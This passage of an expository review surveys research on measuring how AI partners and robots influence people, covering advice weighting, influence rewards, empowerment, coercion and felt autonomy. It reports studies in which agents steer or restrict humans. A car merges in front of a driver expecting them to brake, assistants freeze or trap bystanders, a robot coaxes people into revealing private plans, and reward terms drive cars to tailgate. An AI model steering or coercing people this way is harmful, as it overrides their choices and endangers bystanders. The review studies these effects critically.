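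A switch fraction or a weight of advice can't detect that teammates have picked up a phrase from a robot, because both measures compare one person's answers with the AI's. Comparing the teammates with each other can mislead too, because two cooks who both picked up the phrase from the robot may seem to have influenced each other. Researchers can correctly attribute the shared phrase to the robot by comparing teams that work with it to teams that don't.

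Advice can also spill over into a no-advice group. If a cook who hears the robot's advice talks to a colleague who is supposed to work without it, the colleague's answers shift too, and the difference between the two cooks' answers understates the robot's influence. The experimenter therefore has to assign whole teams to advice or no advice and count each team as one observation.

### Weighing human and AI advice

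A person in a mixed team may hear from several people and several AI systems at once. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, measured how much weight people give each kind of adviser. Sixty people recruited online played an assistant doctor choosing between two diseases. They saw one symptom and one to three diagnoses from fictitious human or AI clinicians. Participants learned that the symptom and every diagnosis each had a 66.7% chance of pointing to the right disease.

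With these figures, each item is twice as likely to point to the true disease as to the other one, so by Bayes' theorem it should double the odds of the disease it points to. If one symptom and one diagnosis both point to appendicitis, the odds of appendicitis are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If they disagree, the odds are even.

Zhong and colleagues used people's confidence ratings to estimate the weights they actually gave:

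log odds = b + w₁S + w₂H + w₃A

S, H and A are the evidence from the symptom, the human clinicians and the AI clinicians. Each item contributes ln 2 if it points to appendicitis and −ln 2 if it points to the other disease. The term b is any general leaning towards appendicitis. Someone who followed Bayes' theorem would have weights of 1. The estimated weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice.

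People therefore trusted their own evidence too much and AI advice slightly too little. The difference between the two kinds of adviser was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but small. When the symptom and a single clinician pointed to different diseases, the right level of confidence was 50%. Leaving out b, the weights imply 57% confidence in the disease the symptom pointed to if the clinician was human and 59% if it was an AI.

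Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight participants gave to human advice as *normative influence*, the pull of social acceptance rather than of useful evidence. They acknowledge that participants may instead have doubted that the AI was as accurate as they had been told. Participants may also have suspected that several AI clinicians were copies of one program and would make the same mistakes, which would be a sensible reason to give them less weight. Participants were told that each clinician had independent information, but the experiment can't show whether they believed it.

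In a second study with 50 people, the accuracy of the symptom and the clinicians varied from case to case. The weights fell to 0.72 for the symptom and 0.30 for both kinds of adviser, and the preference for human advice disappeared. People followed a majority of three clinicians on about 75% of cases when it was more accurate than the lone dissenter, and on about 32% when it was less accurate. They took accuracy into account, but not enough. They chose a disease only 68% of the time even when the evidence made it 99% likely.

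### How much influence was warranted

The weights show how far advice should move a person's confidence. For decisions, the benchmark is the *value of complementary information*, which is the best result a person could expect using both their own information and the advice, minus the best they could expect using their own information alone. This value can be zero even when the advice is good.

The first study by Zhong and colleagues includes such a case. With only the symptom, the best strategy is right 66.7% of the time. If one adviser is added and agrees with the symptom, there is no reason to switch, and if they disagree, the two diseases are equally likely. The best possible accuracy is therefore still 66.7%, which a person can reach without ever switching. With two advisers, switching improves accuracy when both contradict the symptom. This happens in 22% of cases, which is the warranted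 rate of switching. Accuracy then rises to 20/27, or 74.1%, so the complementary value of the two advisers is 7.4 percentage points.

The value of advice also depends on what counts as a good result. A single adviser can't improve the diagnosis, but can show whether to be 80% or 50% confident in it. The conditional mutual information between the disease and the adviser's diagnosis, given the symptom, is 0.073 bits. Zhong and colleagues paid 2 pence for a correct diagnosis and 3 pence for a confidence rating within five points of the correct probability, so even a single adviser could increase participants' earnings.

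The same calculation for the cook requires knowing how sure the cook was. Of the 38 soups on which the cook and the robot first disagreed, suppose the cook was unsure about 18 and sure about 20. The robot was right about 14 of the 18 and 6 of the 20. The cook's best rule is to switch to the robot's answer when unsure, which makes the cook right on 72 + 14 − 4 = 82 soups. If the cook's first answers, with 72 right, were the best the cook could do alone, the robot's complementary value is 10 soups.

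The cook made 18 switches, the same number as the best rule, so by the switch fraction the cook was influenced exactly as much as was warranted. But the cook often switched on the wrong soups, so they ended up right on only 76 and missed six-tenths of the possible gain.

The benchmark also suggests a different reading of the MRI study, where radiologists rarely took the AI's advice. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI 80%, so always following it would have raised accuracy by one percentage point. If their mistakes were independent, the AI was right in only 52% of their disagreements. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do. But whether more influence was warranted depends on whether the radiologists could have told which advice to trust,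 for example from their own doubts.

In the hiring experiment, the warranted influence was close to zero. The researchers had matched the applicants on quality, so a recommendation based on race gave no information about who would do the job better. Following it harmed only the applicants from the other group, not the imaginary employer.

To calculate the benchmark, a researcher needs a record of what the person knew. A doctor may reject advice because of something they noticed about a patient that is not in the file, and a researcher who doesn't know this could mistake the refusal for stubbornness. The researcher also has to work out the best rule on one set of cases and test it on another. Otherwise the rule will fit chance patterns in the data, and people will seem to have ignored useful advice when following it would not have helped.

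## Training robots and agents to raise or lower influence

The herding and advice experiments compared partners whose behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. A designer can also train a partner by adding a measure of influence to its reward. Even if the designer rewards only the result of the task, a partner that can predict how people react may learn to steer them.

### Transfer entropy as a reward

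Jiang, Croft and Burke, who had earlier used transfer entropy to find social cues between people, turned it into a reward in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, accepted in March 2026. Their robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that bring a high numerical reward. Its reward for each action is

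reward = r + φT

Here r is the reward for the task, T is a transfer entropy and φ is a weight. A positive φ rewards the robot for raising T, and a negative φ rewards it for lowering T. An ordinary robot has φ = 0.

T measures how much the other player's past influences the robot's next action, so a positive φ rewards the robot for being influenced. Jiang, Croft and Burke reason that a robot whose moves clearly depend on the other player is easier to read, which helps that player coordinate with it. Any influence on the person would be indirect.

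The robot computes T from values that it has to learn in any case. For each situation and action, a method called Q-learning stores an estimate of the total future reward. The calculation has three steps:

1. Look up the values of the robot's possible actions, given the recent positions of both players. Convert them into probabilities proportional to e raised to each value, and compute the entropy.
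2. Average the values over all the positions the other player could have had, convert the averages in the same way, and compute the entropy again.
3. Subtract the entropy in step 1 from the entropy in step 2.

Suppose a kitchen robot gives a value of 2.2 to the pot that the person did not use last and 0 to the one they did. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the robot chooses these pots with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. When the values are averaged over the person's two possible choices, each pot has a value of 1.1, so the probabilities are equal and the entropy is 1 bit. T is the difference, 0.531 bits.

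This only approximates transfer entropy, because step 2 weights every history equally, including those that never occur. The result also depends on the scale of the values. Doubling them all would raise T to 0.905 bits without changing which pot the robot prefers.

### Meeting and passing in a corridor

To test the reward, Jiang, Croft and Burke used a game in which two players walk towards each other along a corridor five squares wide. Each player has a random objective, either to meet or to pass, and does not know the other's. Both step forward at every turn, going left, right or straight, and after five turns they reach the same row. They succeed or fail together if their objectives match, and otherwise exactly one of them succeeds. Players who move at random succeed half the time in both cases.

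In simulation, pairs of robots learned by playing 30,000 games with each other. "Positive" and "negative" robots had φ = 10 and φ = −10:

| First robot, second robot | Success with matching objectives | First robot's wins with conflicting objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 63.5% | 48.3% |
| Ordinary, positive | 77.0% | 63.4% |
| Positive, positive | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Positive, negative | 65.5% | 43.5% |
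| Ordinary, negative | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Negative, negative | 49.7% | 49.8% |

A positive robot was a better collaborator but an easier opponent, because an ordinary robot could exploit its responsiveness when their objectives conflicted. It also seemed to have more influence. The transfer to its ordinary partner averaged 0.75 bits, compared with 0.56 between two ordinary robots and 0.44 from a negative robot. The penalty on the negative robot did not clearly work as designed, since the transfer to that robot averaged 0.64 bits, no lower than for an ordinary one.

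Penalising transfer did not always harm collaboration either. Jiang, Croft and Burke paired the trained robots with a partner that followed a fixed rule, moving towards the robot to meet it and away from it to pass. When the robot and partner had matching objectives, the ordinary robot succeeded 43% of the time, the positive robot 74% and the negative robot 70%. A robot that responds less may keep a steadier course, which would suit a partner that does all the adjusting.

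It is also unclear why the positive reward worked. Without information about the other player, the trained robots' entropy was always at its maximum of 1.585 bits, so T depended only on how decisive they were with that information. Yet when Jiang, Croft and Burke rewarded decisiveness alone, pairs succeeded only 67% of the time, close to the ordinary robots' rate. In a game with a fixed number of turns, the two rewards should give the same incentive, because T only adds a constant. The rewards may have differed in scale, or the entropy may have been below its maximum earlier in training.

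Twenty-six people then played 100 on-screen rounds with each type of robot. When their objectives matched the robot's, their odds of success with the negative robot were 0.80 times their odds with the positive one (p = 0.022). Someone who succeeded 70% of the time with the positive robot would therefore succeed 65% of the time with the negative one. The positive robot was not significantly better than the ordinary one (p = 0.62). When the objectives conflicted, people did slightly better against the positive robot than against the others, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.17 and 0.21).

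In the physical version, 21 people walked towards a wheeled robot 80 times under the positive policy and 80 times under the negative one. With matching objectives, the odds ratio was 0.81, similar to the screen version, but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). With conflicting objectives, there was no clear difference (p = 0.51). Jiang, Croft and Burke write that people did slightly better against the negative robot, but their reported odds ratio of 0.93 indicates the opposite. They suggest several reasons why the results might differ from the screen version, including people's preferences about personal space and the robot's limited view of human movement.

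These experiments measured people's success, which a responsive robot could raise just by adapting to whatever the person does. A more direct test of influence would compare how often people change what they are doing after each robot takes the same step.

### Predicting how a person will react

A robot can also learn to influence people without any reward for influence. If it predicts how a person will respond to each of its actions and chooses the action with the best predicted result, it will steer the person whenever that improves the result.

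Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied this idea to driving. Autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and stayed out of their way. The new planner assumed that the other driver's path would depend on its own, and chose the car's actions u to maximise

R(x, u, h\*(x, u))

R is the car's reward, x is the current state of the road and h\* is the driver's predicted response. To predict that response, Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the driver would choose the best actions according to the driver's own reward function. They estimated this function by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the function as a weighted sum of features such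 as the distances to lane boundaries and other cars, and says the training data came from a driving simulator.

Sadigh and colleagues' planner had a self-driving car merge in front of a human driver because it predicted that the driver would brake, whereas a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. The car also blocked two lanes to make a driver take the third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. Nobody programmed these movements as signals. A user study suggested that the car could produce the planned changes in drivers' behaviour. The method depends on the driver reacting as predicted, and merging in front of someone who hasn't noticed the car could be dangerous.

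Some reactions appear only the next time people meet the robot. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, studied such reactions with a robot arm that pushed four coloured blocks across a table, leaving some closer to the person than others. The person then stacked the blocks into a tower. One stacking order earned the robot its full reward, but the researchers never told participants which.

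RILI represents the person's strategy as a short list of numbers, which a neural network infers from the last few rounds. A second network uses these numbers and the robot's movements to predict the robot's reward, so training adjusts the numbers to capture whatever about the person affects that reward. The robot maximises its total reward over many rounds. Influencing the person can therefore be useful even when it brings little reward now, if it leads them to a better strategy in the next round. With a new person, the robot keeps the movements it has learned and retrains only the two networks.

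Eighteen people each built 35 towers, working with either RILI or an earlier algorithm called SILI. People working with RILI came closer to the rewarded order over time, while the results with SILI fluctuated. The difference over the last five towers was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test seems to treat all 90 towers as independent observations, although they came from only 18 people.

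The towers are also limited evidence of influence, because Parekh and colleagues had told people how to react. They told a third to build from the top down, a third from the middle out and a third from the ends in. The robot had to infer each person's rule and arrange the blocks accordingly, which it did even for the ends-in rule, which was not in its training. But the experiment does not show how strongly the arrangement would affect people without instructions.

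### Learning from recordings of people

RILI's designers trained it on simulated partners that followed rules they had written. Hong and colleagues instead trained their Overcooked agents entirely on recordings of people playing with each other. Their first experiment used 25 recordings of 1,200 steps each. The training method, offline reinforcement learning, estimates the value of actions from recordings alone. It lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recordings because it might otherwise overrate them.

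This method can combine parts of different recordings into a new strategy. In one recording, a player might pick up a plate by mistake and put it down on the counter. In another, a player might notice a plate nearby and use it to serve the soup. Serving soup earns a reward, so the agent can learn that it is valuable for the other player to have a plate nearby, and therefore valuable to put one there. It can then learn to prompt its partner to serve by placing a plate near them.

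A second version also infers the partner's current strategy from recent play and updates that estimate during the game. In one example, the agent blocked a person's way to the onions, then returned to its own work once the person seemed to be heading for the tomatoes.

Ten people tested the agents in kitchens with new rewards, such as double points for soups made only from tomatoes. Agents trained by offline reinforcement learning earned more than agents that imitated the recordings. The version that inferred the partner's strategy also did better than one that received the same history but was not separately trained to infer strategies.

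Hong and colleagues found much higher rewards in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, and took this as evidence that people had changed their behaviour. This is weak evidence, because nobody can serve a soup until someone has filled a pot and the soup has cooked. The first 100 steps would probably earn less with any partner.

In their other, better test, they paired the agents from the second experiment with a scripted player that always fetched onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then earned about the same, so the best agent's advantage with people must have depended on how people behaved, not just on how well it did its own share of the work. The agent may have influenced people, but it could also have gained by adapting better when they changed plans for their own reasons. Comparing how often people fetched tomatoes when paired with each agent would help to separate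 these explanations.

### Prompting people to reveal their goals

Robots can also influence people in order to learn what they want. In another study of driving from 2016, Sadigh and colleagues rewarded a car for reducing its uncertainty about the driver:

reward = H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × (reward for the car's own goal)

The belief is a probability distribution over the driver's possible internal states, and λ is a weight. For example, a car might edge into a lane to find out whether the driver there will give way.

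Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for situations in which the person's next action will be especially revealing. For each possible goal i, the robot has a prediction πᵢ of what a person with that goal would do next. It scores a situation by how much these predictions disagree:

M = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over all pairs of goals

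D is any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. If M exceeds a threshold, the situation is a *critical decision point*. Suppose a person and a robot have gathered ingredients that could make either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need and doesn't put anything in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to choose between the bowl and the pan, and putting the kale in the bowl reveals that the meal is a salad.

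The cooking robot looks four moves ahead. It prefers actions that suit many recipes, because they will probably help even if its guess is wrong. It also prefers actions that greatly change its belief about the person's goal. In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this approach added only 0.70 unnecessary steps, and the robot identified the recipe earlier than the alternatives did.

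Ghose and colleagues also ran the method on real robots, but one of the researchers played the human part, so these trials show that the system works rather than how ordinary people react. The rules of the cooking task also make it easier for the robot to influence people. People can't wait or repeat a step, so when the robot does the steps that all the recipes share, people soon have to do a step that only some recipes include. A real cook could watch the robot for a while instead.

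### When the measure becomes the target

Suppose a designer rewards the robot in the original kitchen for the mutual information between its choices and the person's, which is also its average counterfactual influence. The person follows the same policy as before and prefers the left pot:

| How often the robot goes right | Influence score | How often the person picks left |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 bits | 90% |
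| Nine times in ten | 0.211 bits | 82% |
| Half the time | 0.531 bits | 50% |

The robot gets the highest score by deciding with a coin toss, which repeatedly drives the person away from the pot they prefer. It scores zero if it always stays out of the way. A robot trained on this reward alone would learn to get in the person's way.

Rewarding transfer from the person to the robot has a different flaw. T is 0.531 bits whether the robot goes nine times in ten to the pot the person has just used or leaves that pot free nine times in ten, so only the task reward r can favour leaving it free. The robot could also raise T by learning larger differences between its values, without changing which pot has the highest value.

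Jiang, Croft and Burke found a harmful effect of this kind in simulated motorway driving. The car earned rewards for matching the speed of traffic, avoiding collisions and staying in the right-hand lane. Its reward also included a transfer term with a weight between −10 and 10. Cars with positive weights drove faster, left shorter gaps and crashed more often. Transfer was higher when other vehicles were close, so closing the gap increased it. The researchers suggest that the car might speed up behind others to make them change lanes.

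Cars with moderately negative weights drove more slowly and kept larger gaps, but collisions increased again at weights below about −4, apparently because the cars were ignoring the traffic. The driving reward, excluding the transfer term, changed little for weights between −2 and 2 and fell outside that range. The other vehicles followed fixed driving rules, so these results don't show how real drivers would respond. In the corridor experiments, people did not do significantly worse with the positive robot in any comparison.

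Rewarding a robot for gaining information about a person can be just as misleading. Ghose and colleagues adapted the 2016 reward for reducing uncertainty to their cooking task, and it led to 7.02 unnecessary steps per recipe, ten times as many as their own method. In one trial with a real robot, the robot fetched an onion while the researcher was making a smoothie. The adapted reward included a term for helping with the most likely recipe, but this did not prevent such mistakes.

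A person may not benefit from revealing useful information. Ghose and colleagues also tested their method in hide-and-seek, where the robot seeker showed itself so that the hider would take evasive action, then dropped out of sight and watched where the hider went next. This helped the seeker catch the hider sooner. The skill that lets a robot help with a salad would also let it discover a plan that someone wanted to keep private.

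Leaving influence out of the reward avoids these ways of inflating a score, but the robot will still steer people towards whatever the reward contains. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective can make people perform worse, and call for agents that are properly uncertain about what people value. In their tomato kitchen, blocking the onions improves the result only if tomato soup is worth more. If the customers wanted onion soup, the agent would still block the person, and its reward would still go up.

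## Loss of options as a measure of coercion

A robot that blocks the way to the onions changes what a cook does by taking an option away. Whether that counts as coercion depends on the definition. For the philosopher Allen Wood, coercing someone into an act means narrowing their acceptable choices to that one. Robert Nozick focused on threats in 1969, and *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) reports that most later accounts follow him in treating coercion as the use of threats to put pressure on a person's will. *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* (E-International Relations) explains that coercion on Nozick's account always involves a proposal and occurs only if the person gives in to it.

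A cooperative partner can meet Wood's definition without anyone intending it. For example, a robot that parks in a narrow kitchen to stir a pot may leave the cook with only one usable station. Parking there would not meet Nozick's definition, which requires a proposal.

The definitions also disagree about threats that remove no options. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Nozick's example of a successful bluff, which coerces someone who was in fact free to act. If a robot announces that it will throw away any soup cooked in the left pot, but has no arm to do so, a cook who obeys has lost no options. Counting lost options can therefore detect, at most, coercion in Wood's sense. Tests from 2026 of deliberate coercion between AI agents instead measure whether an agent resorts to threats or pressure to get its way.

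### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to count options in 2005. A person's *empowerment* is the largest amount of information their actions can carry about their future situation:

E = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A

A is the person's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the situation that follows. Communication engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel from A to S′.

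Suppose a kitchen has four stations and the cook can walk to any of them. The mutual information is largest when the cook picks each station equally often, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If shutters close three of the stations, every action ends at the same place and the empowerment falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Empowerment depends on how reliably the cook can reach each outcome, as well as on the number of outcomes. Suppose there are two stations, and a robot diverts the cook to the wrong one a tenth of the time. The cook's empowerment is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If the robot diverts the cook half the time, the empowerment is zero, even though the cook can still end up at either station.

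The cook's habits don't affect the result, because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of acting. A cook who always uses the first station has the same 2 bits as one who moves between all four.

*Disempowerment* is a fall in empowerment relative to a stated reference. With an empty kitchen as the reference, here are three robots that can work the shutters or a set of lamps before each of the cook's moves:

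| Robot | Transfer entropy to the cook | Cook's empowerment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always closes the same three stations | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Closes three stations at random each time | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Lights a lamp over a random station that needs work | 1.37 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The figure of 1.37 bits holds if the cook goes to the lit station nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. The first robot has zero transfer entropy because its record never changes, yet it leaves the cook no choice. The lamp has high transfer entropy although it removes none of the cook's options, and the robot that forces every move has the highest value. Transfer entropy therefore can't distinguish helpful signals from shutters.

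Empowerment also has a limitation. It falls when a robot removes an option, but not when the robot only penalises the cook for choosing it. Suppose a robot leaves all four stations open but knocks the soup on the floor whenever the cook uses any station except the first. The cook can still bring about four different results, so empowerment stays at 2 bits, even though three of those results leave soup on the floor.

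### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, applied a version of this measure to people whom an AI assistant is not trying to help. In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one.

They tested the idea on simulated people in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to a goal, and whenever one arrived, a new goal appeared somewhere else. Neither could pass through a box. The assistant could move boxes and was trained by reinforcement learning to serve the user. One version maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither version's objective included the bystander.

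Yang and colleagues define the bystander's disempowerment as

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

where J adds up the bystander's empowerment over all the situations that arise in an episode, giving slightly less weight to later ones. The reference is an assistant that acts at random. For each kind of assistant they generated 100 layouts and counted those where D was above zero:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
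|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any fall, however small, so about half the layouts would count even if the trained and random assistants differed only by estimation error. Five of the eight rates lie between 43% and 61%, so they are weak evidence that the assistants did systematic harm. The 96% rate is stronger evidence, as is the gap between the two objectives in the last two rows, which is highly significant and arose on the same layouts. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which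 removes that incentive.

In one of the layouts with the worst losses, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and waited in it until the user moved. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and an assistant never let them out because the user's goal never appeared there.

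The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because the measure compares the assistant with one that acts at random, which sometimes moves the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the bystander loses no options, because they would have stayed in the corner anyway. Philosophers who follow Nozick also have to choose a baseline when they distinguish threats from offers. They compare a proposal either with what would have happened anyway or with what the person is entitled to. A trapped person may well be entitled to help, but neither a random assistant nor an idle one represents that entitlement.

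Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander has a net loss of empowerment. They consider trade-offs, which are actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes six more trade-offs than the random one, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, the bystander loses at least 3 bits and is worse off overall unless the rest of the assistant's behaviour restores that much. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it does show that the loss comes from the assistant's choices, since a layout that offers trade-offs does no harm if the assistant declines them.

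Yang and colleagues tried one remedy, which was to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared this joint objective with the user-only one on 110 layouts in which each player had to fetch a key before reaching a goal. The user-only assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts, a much higher rate than in the first experiment, so the rate depends heavily on layout design. In 52% of the 106, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the others it made no significant difference. It raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's. Yang and colleagues weighted the two players equally for convenience and know of no principled way to choose better weights. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which would be difficult for a robot in a hospital corridor.

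The simulated people followed fixed route-planning rules and never learned to avoid the assistant or work around it. Real bystanders might learn to do so and recover some of their options, or they might give up on those options sooner.

### Empowerment and plasticity

A person who shares a task both shapes the situation and responds to it. Abel and colleagues use *plasticity* for the capacity to respond, meaning how far an agent's inputs shape what it does. They measure plasticity as the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions, and empowerment as the directed information from its actions to its observations. If the partner is the person's whole environment, the person's plasticity equals the partner's empowerment. In their example of two poker players, a player with more chips can place more bets and so has more ways to affect the opponent.

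Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't maximise both plasticity and empowerment over the same period. The conservation law for directed information implies that the two add up to the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations, which can't exceed the entropy of either. A cook with four possible actions therefore has at most 200 bits to divide between them over 100 steps, and any bits used for plasticity are unavailable for empowerment.

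They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can only react. In the last room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In the rooms in between, the lever partly controls the light.

A partner can strongly influence someone without disempowering them, because the theorem covers only what one particular agent does in one particular environment. A cook who always goes to the station under a randomly lit lamp has the full 200 bits of plasticity and, in this sense, no empowerment, even though every station is open. Empowerment as a capacity would still be 2 bits per step, since the cook could have ignored the lamp.

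Low plasticity also doesn't mean that a person is free. The limit only caps plasticity and empowerment, so both can be zero, as they are for the cook when the robot always closes the same three stations. Abel and colleagues show that plasticity is zero in any deterministic environment, because nothing the agent reacts to could have been different.

The trade-off also holds only within a single period. Two cooks who take turns leading can each have high plasticity one minute and high empowerment the next, which seems to describe good teamwork.

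### The spoiled tomato soup

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that closed off an option without being told to. In one of the paper's Overcooked kitchens, players could serve soup made from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes were further away. A common training method, fictitious co-play, first produces a pool of agents that learn by playing for score, then trains a final agent to work with all of them. In this kitchen, every agent in the pool learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent never trained with a partner that made anything else. When a person put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

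Yu and colleagues paired several agents with a scripted player that only put tomatoes in pots. Agents trained with fictitious co-play and two similar methods scored between 16 and 23. An agent trained with their method, which fills the training pool with partners that have random hidden preferences, scored 278.

With real people the difference was smaller. The three score-trained agents put the wrong ingredient in a pot that already held tomatoes about 0.4 times per game, compared with 0.21 for the new agent. Only the new agent added tomatoes correctly, 1.41 times per game. Its score with people who preferred onions was still similar to the others', at 340 compared with 325 to 344. The sixty volunteers were spread over five kitchens, so these figures come from about a dozen people.

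A player whose tomato soups keep going wrong has only one choice left that earns points. That fits Wood's definition of coercion, even without a threat or intention. But the number of wrong placements is a poor measure of the pressure, because they become rarer when the pressure works. Someone who gives up on tomatoes after the first ruined pot adds nothing more to the count. The counts also come from games in which Yu and colleagues had told people to score as high as possible, and they point out that players might simply have adapted to the agent.

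Empowerment would not detect this problem. Suppose that next to an idle partner, the person always succeeds in making whichever soup they try, but next to the score-trained agent, onion soup always works while four in five tomato soups end up mixed. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because a mixed soup counts as an outcome like any other and the person's choice of ingredient still determines whether the result is an onion soup or something else.

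A direct measurement would test each of the person's possible goals separately. The experimenter randomly assigns people to work with either the score-trained agent or an agent that stands still. In some rounds, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which soup to tell the person to make. The loss of the tomato option is the difference between the two groups in the share of tomato rounds that end with a tomato soup on the counter. In the example, that share falls from 100% with the still agent to 20% with the score-trained one. In other rounds, people choose for themselves, and the experimenter records which ingredient they reach for first. If people in the score-trained group give up on tomatoes more often, the agent has influenced them, and the instructed rounds show whether it did so by making tomato soup harder to complete. People who gave up on tomatoes even though their tomato soups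 were succeeding must have had another reason, such as copying the agent.

### Fewer options and felt autonomy

Researchers can also ask people how free they feel. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as strong wind or a failing propeller. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI greyed out and disabled none, two, four or five of them, depending on the group.

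People with one option chose faster and were correct more often than any other group. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy. The one-option group was bound to do best, because in the nine videos that counted towards accuracy the remaining option was always the right one. The experiment therefore shows what can be gained when a perfect AI leaves people no choice, and Faas and colleagues stress that the gain would be smaller with a less accurate AI.

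Felt autonomy showed a similar break. These are averages on a seven-point scale, calculated from the coefficients of Faas and colleagues' statistical model:

| Options | Choice in bits | After video 1 | After video 5 | After video 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.31 | 4.10 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.79 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 4.76 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

Averaged over the session, people with one option felt less autonomous than each of the other groups (p < 0.001). They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The gaps were small at first and mostly grew. Going from two options to one had the largest effect, although it removes only 1 bit. Going from six to two removes 1.58 bits and seems to have had little effect. A count in bits therefore doesn't track how restricted people feel. Wood's definition, which draws the line at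 one remaining choice, fits these results better.

One of the two questions used for the autonomy score was whether the available actions restricted people so much that they could hardly make their own decisions. This nearly describes the one-option screen, so some difference in scores was likely regardless of how people felt about their work. Among people with a real choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. Everyone learned after each decision whether the drone had survived, so success may have made people feel more autonomous.

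A second experiment varied how an agent gave the same help. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, recruited 100 people to chase targets through a maze with an artificial partner, and analysed data from 97 of them. Each maze had two targets, and the pair could catch one only by closing in from both sides. The better target was hard for a person to identify but easy for the agent. One version of the agent tried to support whatever the person seemed to be doing. A second displayed the better target, and a third moved in a way that made its own choice of target obvious.

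Both kinds of guidance led people to catch the best target more often than mere support did, with no significant difference between the two. People felt they had more initiative when the agent guided them by its movements. However, the open display used a slightly different screen, and only one question measured the feeling of initiative.

The rules of the game suggest that the feeling had little to do with the options people had. Nobody could catch a target alone, and neither player could turn back. Once the agent had committed itself to the upper passage, the lower target was out of reach, whether or not a display had announced the plan. A detour that reveals the agent's plan early may even close off the other target sooner. (Whether it is manipulative to guide people in a way they don't notice is a separate question.)

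Faas and colleagues conclude from their results that if a little choice is enough to keep people feeling autonomous, a designer could offer *pseudo-choices*, options that make no practical difference. People would then report plenty of autonomy on a questionnaire, even though a count of distinct outcomes would show none. Both measurements are worth taking because either can be wrong in cases where the other is right.

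### Wanted restrictions and hard calculations

Many losses of options are welcome. A cook may ask the robot to lock the oven while children are in the kitchen. A robot that has finished three of the four dishes leaves the cook only one to make, which reduces the cook's empowerment by 2 bits but saves an hour's work. Even a considerate partner has to take up space and use some of the pots, which limits what the cook can do. A loss of empowerment is therefore a reason to check whether the person asked for the restriction, can lift it, or would object on learning about it, because the formula doesn't include these factors.

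People can also value an option without using it, or not value it at all. Ten identical spoons in ten drawers add more than 3 bits if the analyst records which spoon the cook took. Someone has to decide which outcomes to treat as different and which are acceptable, and that decision can easily matter more than the arithmetic.

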